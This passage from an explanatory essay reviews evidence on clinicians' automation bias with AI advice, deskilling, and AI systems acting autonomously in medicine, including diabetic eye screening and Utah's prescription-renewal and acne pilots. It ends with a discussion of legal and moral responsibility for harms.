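| Break-even for right answers lost | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| Final answers wrong | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The physicians and students lost right answers at almost the same rate. That rate was too high for the physicians, whose AI was fairly good, but acceptable for the students, whose AI was worse. The students avoided a larger share of their AI's errors, but three cases are too few to conclude much about students in general.

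The AI's scores again come from neatly written cases, so they don't measure the work of examining a patient and deciding which facts matter. The trials are therefore better evidence about whether doctors can recognise a wrong answer than about whether hospitals could do without doctors.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias directly by planting errors in the advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six cases between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to evaluate their output. Half received ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with a serious error in three of the six cases.

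The doctors with normal advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The scores include three cases in which both groups had normal advice. If the errors didn't affect scores on those cases, the gap in the other three was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors with faulty advice do worse than doctors with none.

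Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

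AI advice can mislead clinicians even when they form their own judgement first. The dermatology physicians and the rheumatology students all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and many still gave up a correct one. The same could happen to a radiologist who looks at the image before the AI's suggestion.

The students' confidence also stopped predicting whether they were right after they used the chatbot. Before, they were correct more often when they felt more certain. Doctors normally use that feeling to decide when to look something up or ask a colleague, so if it becomes unreliable, their errors could become harder to notice as well as more common.

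Omissions are hard for even skilled doctors to notice. They made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations. For example, the AI might not mention a necessary test. A doctor can spot a wrong dose by reading the plan line by line, but to find a missing test she has to make her own plan and compare the two, which takes about as long as working without AI.

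In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The ratings were an average from three LLMs, so these physicians had help from other models in spotting errors.

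### Explanations and citations

Explaining AI advice to clinicians may not help them tell good advice from bad. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations didn't remove the harm. Work by Umerenkov and colleagues suggests that an LLM's explanations can influence whether clinicians accept its advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

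Citations seem more promising than explanations, because a doctor can read the source and judge for herself. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each passage that CORA cited supported its answer. The table shows what happened when physician and AI disagreed and one of them was right:

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
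| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were much more willing to follow an answer when a citation seemed to support it, whether or not the answer was correct. A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the drug is the first choice for this patient. The physicians often missed this difference, even with the relevant sentences highlighted.

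The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some citations may have looked supportive because the wrong answer already seemed plausible. Testing this would take an experiment with deliberately good and bad citations. Even so, the physicians used citations fairly sensibly overall. CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters thought a citation supported its answer and 66% when they didn't, so the citations were informative, but they were least informative in the cases where a doctor most needed a warning.

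### Time and standing to disagree

In most of these trials, doctors had several minutes for each case and no patients waiting. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on pathology experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, where it mattered whether the estimate was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their answer from one side of 25% to the other to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

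Under time pressure, the experts gave up right answers about as often as without it (7% of assessments), but their estimates were less accurate. This is a little surprising, since the FDA's rules are based on the assumption that hurried professionals will defer more. However, the numbers are small, and an expert estimating cells on a screen is under less strain than a nurse with a full waiting room.

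Much less of this research examines whether clinicians have the standing to overrule AI. A volunteer in an experiment can reject the AI's advice without upsetting anyone. In a hospital, a junior doctor may have to explain why she overruled a system that her employer bought, but nobody asks her to explain why she agreed with it.

The patient's presence can also make it harder for a clinician to act on AI advice. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the developers of an AI tool first planned to have it comment when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it, so the developers moved the comments earlier.

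### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual order by having an LLM check the clinician's work. The clinician sees the patient and writes notes, a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and the LLM reviews each step in the background. A green mark means the review raised no concerns. A yellow mark comes with a comment the clinician can ignore, and a red mark opens a warning she has to read before she goes on, though the decision is still hers.

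This design meets the first condition for a useful check better than most designs do, because the clinician has judged the case before the AI comments. It also interrupts her only when the AI finds a problem, so she doesn't have to read hundreds of correct recommendations to find a wrong one.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), who work at Penda and OpenAI, reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave about half of its clinicians an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors by clinicians who had the tool. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

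*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at the same network. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days.

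Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The true effect could be between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. But experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group.

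In primary care, where many patients recover whatever the clinician does, records often improve without a clear improvement in health. The clinics also already had regular audits, which left less room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

The trial also showed how clinicians respond to correct warnings. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. Since nearly all the advice was sound, most of the unjustified decisions must have been to ignore at least part of it.

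Over-reliance, the main focus of discussions of automation bias, was therefore the smaller problem here. A clinician who has already made up her mind resists good suggestions as well as bad ones.

### An AI that interviews the patient

Google has also tried a restricted version of AMIE, its experimental system for medical conversations, which Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. AMIE interviews the patient in a text chat, and a second program checks each of its messages and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice specific to that patient. AMIE then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

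A doctor later reads the note and draft message alongside the full conversation. She can edit the note and approve the message, or speak to the patient herself, and she stays responsible for the decision. Because she doesn't have to watch the conversation live, one doctor can supervise many interviews.

Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors in 60 scenarios. They compared AMIE with early-career doctors, and with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, none of whom could give advice either. Independent physicians rated AMIE's interviews and notes more highly, and the decisions reached after a supervising doctor's review were also better. But the human interviewers had to follow an unfamiliar process designed for an AI, and the researchers accept that the experiment probably underestimated them.

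In this arrangement the supervising doctor doesn't judge the case independently, because she learns about the patient only from answers to the AI's questions and reads its proposed diagnosis along with the facts. If AMIE never asked the student whether her headache came on suddenly, the doctor might notice the gap in the transcript, or she might read a tidy note that proposes migraine and approve it.

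The first results with real patients come from a more cautious version. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched each conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient seemed in danger, and corrected any mistakes afterwards. None of the physicians had to step in. AMIE told the patients about possible diagnoses to discuss, and their own doctors received the transcript and a summary before seeing them.

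Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnoses. AMIE's list included the right one in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

The clinic had screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems and pregnant patients. The study had no comparison group, and 100 conversations are too few to reveal a rare but serious mistake. The doctors had seen AMIE's list before they made their own diagnoses, so the similar ratings don't come from independent judgements.

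Google's later work has mostly gone back to simulations. In June 2026, *AMIE for disease management in Nature* reported that AMIE matched 21 primary care doctors at managing illness over time in simulated consultations. In August, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) reported expert-level performance in simulated video consultations. A randomised study with real patients across the United States, described in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, should give better evidence of whether the supervision works.

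*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, but couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had its report from those of doctors who didn't. This is reassuring about automation bias, though it could also mean that the reports had little influence on the doctors' decisions.

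### Loss of skill

A doctor may lose her skill at catching errors if an AI does most of the work. In the opening example, if she corrected 40% of the AI's errors instead of 60%, 4.9% of cases would end in error, and her review would have almost no benefit.

The best-known evidence is a Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It covered four centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel, and looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

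The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's highlights become less attentive when they have to search alone.

But the study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 counting those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. Patients may also have differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed. The result hardest for deskilling to explain is the detection rate with AI, 25.3%, which was lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. Deskilling could explain this only if the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help. A change in patients or workload would explain both drops more simply.

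Three months is also a short time for people who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have developed a habit of waiting for the highlight, which they might drop after a few weeks without the highlights. The study didn't follow them long enough to find out. A different worry is that students who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

Clinicians can also learn from AI. During the Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, as they learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered these alerts. They had to make each decision before they saw the AI's feedback, whereas the Polish doctors saw the AI's highlights while they were still examining the patient. Nobody has tested whether this difference in timing explains the different results, and the Kenyan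 clinicians may have learned partly how to write notes that avoid red alerts.

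## AI authorised to act in a clinician's place

Letting a good AI system act without a clinician's review is appealing because the review takes time and sometimes adds errors. Regulators have allowed this for a few narrow tasks, including screening for diabetic eye disease.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. People with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician also reading the images. A staff member in an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result.

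Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They recruited 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites, and compared the software with expert readers who had better images. They had decided in advance that it must detect more than 85% of people with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5% of the others. The results for the 819 people with complete data were:

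| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referred to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Told to return in a year | 25 | 556 |

The software correctly identified 87% of the people with disease and 90% of those without it. For people told to return in a year, the chance of having the disease was 4.3%, compared with 24% before the test. That risk isn't trivial, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the next year's test could detect it. The 65 people referred unnecessarily would only have had an eye examination they were probably due anyway.

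IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore. By 2024 the FDA had also cleared two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, and American insurers have had a billing code for such tests since 2021. The best evidence of benefit is a 2024 trial in which Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been screened, compared with 22% of the others. But of the 25 whose AI result was abnormal, only 16 saw a specialist.

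This task suits a machine unusually well because the software answers one question from a photograph and doesn't depend on what the patient remembers to mention. Experts can also establish the right answer, and doubtful cases go to a human.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone much further. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular state rules for a company testing a product. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, a health technology company. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a renewal costs $4 and the service covers about 190 medicines. They range from melatonin to the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm.

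The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system checks a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician.
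3. The AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires.
4. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician.

The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists know when a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

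Human review decreases in three phases. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, then the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and finally 5–10% of renewals each month. The AI is therefore an adviser in the first phase and a substitute from the second phase onwards.

Accounts differ on how many reviews the pilot requires before the AI can act alone. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, while the law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement sorts the medicines into at least nine groups, so Dinsmore's reading would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone in all of them.

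### What Doctronic's results show

Seven months after the launch, physicians were still reviewing every renewal in advance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The results for the first five months come from Doctronic's own physicians. For every 1,000 cases, their percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Cases | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
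| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Refer to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI overcautious) |

A second physician then reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases the AI had recommended for renewal. Doctronic has publicly described this as 97% agreement with doctors, which is generous because the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Even if two doctors each approved a random 91% of renewals, at least one of them would approve about 99%.

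Both physicians objected to the same 3% or so of renewals. If their objections had been random, they would have agreed on less than 1%, so many of these renewals probably did have a problem. The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they couldn't object because of a fact it had failed to ask about.

Newer figures, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and summarised by Nonalgorithmic, cover January to September. Patients made 2,317 renewal requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Some of the rest may have failed at an early step, such as when the drug wasn't on the list. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals in which both physicians had safety concerns and disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed every completed renewal, those 13 make up a little over 2% of the total.

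The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that no one had reported a serious safety incident at about three months. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but a physician and an AI can agree and both be wrong.

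The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often it agrees with physicians, but not what score it has to reach. The researchers who tested the eye software set their pass marks before they saw any results. Utah, by contrast, will see the results before it has to decide whether a score such as 97% is good enough.

### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues initial prescriptions for acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

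ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage slightly differently, as covering 500 patients with a daily review. The AI chooses from a fixed set of treatments based on photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers. It can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe.

This resembles the eye test more than Doctronic's service does. The task is narrow, the AI can't invent a treatment, and a mistake will usually mean irritated skin or some wasted weeks. A few mistakes would be more serious. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, and a photograph won't reveal an early pregnancy.

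Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases before the pilot. If they disagree with 4% in Utah too, there is a more than 98% chance of at least one disagreement in the first 100 patients. The state therefore needs to know how serious the disagreements are and how many are too many.

Utah has also authorised Legion Health's AI to renew prescriptions for a narrow set of psychiatric drugs, as described in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). August AI had approval for routine refills and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor exercise plans, but neither had started by early October.

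### What an error-free run would prove

Suppose a system gets through its first 100 cases without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>. With an error rate of 3%, that is about 5%, so an error-free run of 100 cases can't rule out a rate of nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. After an error-free run, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

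| Cases without an error | True error rate could still be | Errors per 100,000 prescriptions at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |

Five hundred cases without an error may be reassuring enough for acne creams, but they would be a weak basis for letting the AI handle blood thinners unsupervised, since an error could cause a stroke or a serious bleed.

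These limits also depend on reviewers noticing every error. If they notice only 60% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 5% when they find none in 100 cases, or about 1% when they find none in 500.

The reviewed cases also have to resemble the ones that follow. Even if 250 patients were spread evenly over 190 medicines, each medicine would have only one or two patients. In practice, common drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol would make up most of the sample, and the reviewers might never see a case involving flecainide. Reviewing 250 cases for each class of drug would help, though the sample could still include few or no cases of a rare drug in that class.

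Doctronic may also change the system after physicians have checked it. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines, since physicians thought 31% of its referrals were overcautious. That would make the service more useful, but the system might also approve some cases that it now correctly refers. The cautious version's good record would therefore be weaker evidence of how well a less cautious version performs.

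### The case for letting the AI decide

Supporters' first argument is that care is hard to get. Doctronic's proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, states that all but five of Utah's counties have areas with too few primary care doctors. Patients run out of pills while they wait for an appointment or for an office to return a pharmacist's call. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription.

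Faster renewals wouldn't necessarily prevent 30% of those deaths. Some patients stop because of side effects or because they can't afford the drug, and the $4 renewal fee doesn't cover the cost of the pills. Still, for someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets, a prompt renewal is probably better than three weeks without them.

Consistency is perhaps a better argument. According to Doctronic, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. Its AI asks about side effects and checks for interactions at every renewal, which a family doctor approving forty prescriptions in four minutes won't do. On this view, it is fairer to compare the AI with the renewals patients get now than with a careful half-hour consultation.

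Supporters can also cite the trials in which an AI working alone did better than doctors who used it, though those trials mostly used written cases that supplied the relevant facts. A photograph of the retina comes close to supplying the facts an AI needs, but a prescription renewal depends heavily on what the patient types into a phone.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thinks the pilot should be analysed seriously rather than dismissed, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She also warned that patients who no longer see a doctor for renewals could miss preventive care, and that there was no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one with ten volunteer clinicians.

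### What the doctors object to

Utah's medical board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

The state rejected the demand for immediate suspension the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the AI does its own assessment. The response is a good answer to that demand, but it contains less about what should happen once physicians stop approving renewals in advance.

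The board's claim is also stricter than ordinary practice, since doctors commonly authorise several refills at once. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, made a more careful argument in June. It accepted that AI can help with routine work, but said that agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that a system is safe. It opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems.

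The most specific objection is that the AI may not have the medical records it needs. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (2026), which Nonalgorithmic summarises, Jaiswal and colleagues note that public documents don't show that Doctronic has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. The AI asks whether a patient has had the necessary blood tests, but she may not know the results. Her kidney function could have declined since her last visit without her feeling any different. Because the right dose of apixaban can depend on kidney function, the AI could renew the wrong dose even if she answered every question truthfully and it followed its guidelines.

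In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this objection in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It discussed whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot, and compared the information available to the AI with what clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. Officials later listed improved requirements for health records among their changes to the pilot. If the AI could read the kidney result, the apixaban problem would be much easier to solve.

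A record can't replace an examination, though. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't. A home monitor would help if the patient owns one and reports the reading accurately.

Some patients will give false answers to get a drug. They can work out which answers lead to approval, and this is easier with an AI that applies the same rules every time than with a doctor. People also lie to doctors, but a doctor may notice that someone looks unwell or seems oddly well prepared. Outside testers found weaknesses in Doctronic's system when they deliberately tried to manipulate it, though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the system's safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users.

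Excluding controlled substances removes the most obvious reason for patients to lie, but not every reason. The list in the agreement includes a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The state has since removed one drug from the list but did not name it in its slides. A more common problem may be that patients play down side effects because they are afraid of running out of pills.

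Rare cases and gradual changes are harder to detect. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, reviewers read 100 of them, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The reviewers have about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous renewal each month. If the ordinary error rate rose from 1% to 3%, perhaps after a software update, they would expect three errors in their sample instead of one. But in about one month in five they would still see one or none, and could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

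If an AI that renews prescriptions gets worse over time, its mistakes can affect every patient who uses it, whereas a doctor who gets worse affects only her own patients. Utah's officials are considering checks for such decline as one form of long-term regulation. These checks would work better if they tracked hospital admissions and abnormal blood tests for all patients instead of relying on a small sample of conversations.

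### Skin-cancer apps

Apps that assess moles from a user's photographs have a much worse record than the eye test, though the two seem similar. A Northwestern University study published in November 2026 tested ten consumer skin-cancer apps, and none met its accuracy benchmarks.

A 2020 review by Karoline Freeman, Jacqueline Dinnes and colleagues had found similar problems. It identified only nine studies of such apps, covering six products. SkinVision, the best studied, detected about 80% of cancerous or precancerous moles and correctly cleared 78% of the others. If 30 of 1,000 moles were cancerous or precancerous, an app with those figures would miss 6 and wrongly flag 213 harmless ones.

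The setting explains part of the difference. Clinic staff photograph the whole area the eye test needs with a suitable camera, and retake blurred pictures. The app's user chooses the mole, the lighting and the angle, and may never photograph a dangerous mole on her back. A patient whose eye test misses something has another appointment in a year, but someone whose app classifies a mole as harmless may have no reason to look at it again.

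### Where the law permits or forbids it

Some American states have ruled out substitution in particular areas. Illinois did so for therapy in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. A therapist there can't let an AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients, and must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The law still allows AI to handle administrative work such as scheduling, and it doesn't stop anyone from confiding in a general chatbot.

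Nevada also restricted AI in mental health care in 2025. In California, a health insurer may use AI to process claims, but only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. This rule is close to what the public wants, since few Americans would let AI decide insurance claims alone.

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber under federal law if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and that Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI.

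Until such a law passes, the legal status of Utah's pilots under federal law remains unclear. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, and a state can't waive federal law. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that they wouldn't say in an interview whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

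Utah is already considering what should replace temporary waivers. One idea in the state's slides is to license an AI somewhat like a doctor, with an FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" under state supervision. Another is to treat each system as an experimental treatment and require a monitored trial. Officials also told the medical board that they had about 40 new pilot proposals to assess.

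## Who is responsible for the outcome

Suppose an AI in Utah renews a blood thinner at the old dose for a woman whose kidneys have got worse since her last blood test, and she has a serious bleed. When her family asks who is responsible, they could mean what caused the bleed, who deserves blame, or who has to pay.

To decide whether an act caused a harm, lawyers usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. The AI's renewal passes this test, but so do the pharmacist's decision to hand over the pills, the state's decision to allow the pilot, and the woman's own request. Many people can be causally responsible for a harm without having done anything wrong.

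Someone deserves blame only if they acted badly, given what they knew and could control. The woman answered the AI's questions truthfully and couldn't feel that her kidneys were failing, so she deserves no blame. Legal liability is a duty to compensate the victim. It often follows blame, but under a rule called strict liability, the maker of a defective product owes compensation even if it took all reasonable care. Someone can also deserve blame without being liable. A doctor who approves forty prescriptions unread deserves some blame even if all forty turn out to be right, but no patient can sue her, because she harmed nobody.

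### The argument from choice

Many people think that someone who acts on a chatbot's answer has only herself to blame. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. She knew that the system makes mistakes.
2. She could have checked its answer.
3. She had another way to get help.
4. Nobody invited her to rely on it.
5. So she must answer for the result.

All four premises could be true of the man on a blood thinner who is due to have a tooth out. If he stops the drug on a chatbot's advice, ignores its reminder to ring his dentist and has a stroke, most people would say that he took the risk himself. In many other cases, at least one premise is false.

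Most users know that chatbots make mistakes, but few know how often, or on which questions. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär cites work suggesting that people overestimate chatbots' competence because the answers resemble human reasoning. Users who know that chatbots sometimes make mistakes haven't necessarily accepted the risk of relying on an unreliable one, just as a driver who knows that brakes sometimes fail hasn't necessarily accepted the risk of driving a car with bad brakes.

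The second premise fails for the student with the sudden headache, who wouldn't know what to look up. Courts don't always expect people to check, either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian passenger followed wrong advice from the airline's chatbot about a discount for bereaved travellers. Air Canada pointed out that another page of its website gave the right rule, but the tribunal saw no reason for him to check one part of the site against another. It also rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

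If a woman can't afford a doctor and a chatbot is the best source she has, following its advice is reasonable, and she isn't to blame when a reasonable choice turns out badly. That doesn't make the chatbot's maker responsible for her poverty, though it may be responsible for how well the chatbot works.

Whether anyone invited a user to rely on a chatbot depends on more than the terms of use. On its help page, for example, Microsoft suggests asking Copilot Health what kind of care to look for. A chatbot that asks about symptoms and then offers to write a treatment plan also invites the user to rely on it.

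Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that she bears some responsibility, not that nobody else does. Many American states, including California, divide the loss by fault, so if an injury costs a patient $1 million and the jury finds her 40% at fault, she can recover $600,000. In a few states, such as Alabama, a plaintiff whose own carelessness contributed to the harm usually recovers nothing for negligence, which is closer to the argument's conclusion.

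The first two premises are more often true of clinicians, who have the training to check an answer. But a doctor may not have chosen to rely on the system if her hospital requires her to use it and gives her six seconds for each prescription.

### Gaps and crumple zones

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. On his account, people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The engineer who wrote every rule of an old symptom checker could do both. But the behaviour of a machine that learns depends on its experience, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

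One reply is that a maker doesn't need to foresee a particular error to be responsible for it. If a company's tests show that its chatbot misses one emergency in ten, the company knows the chatbot will fail some patients, even though it can't know which ones. It can decide whether to release the chatbot, what to warn people about, and which questions the chatbot should refuse. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) also argues that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology.

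These replies work for errors that testing reveals, or would have revealed, but less well when everyone took reasonable care and the system failed in a way nobody had imagined. Strict liability can still require someone to compensate the victim, even if nobody deserves blame. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome because it spares people the blame for tragic choices.

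The opposite worry is that the wrong person gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Their highly automated work had given them little chance to practise for this.

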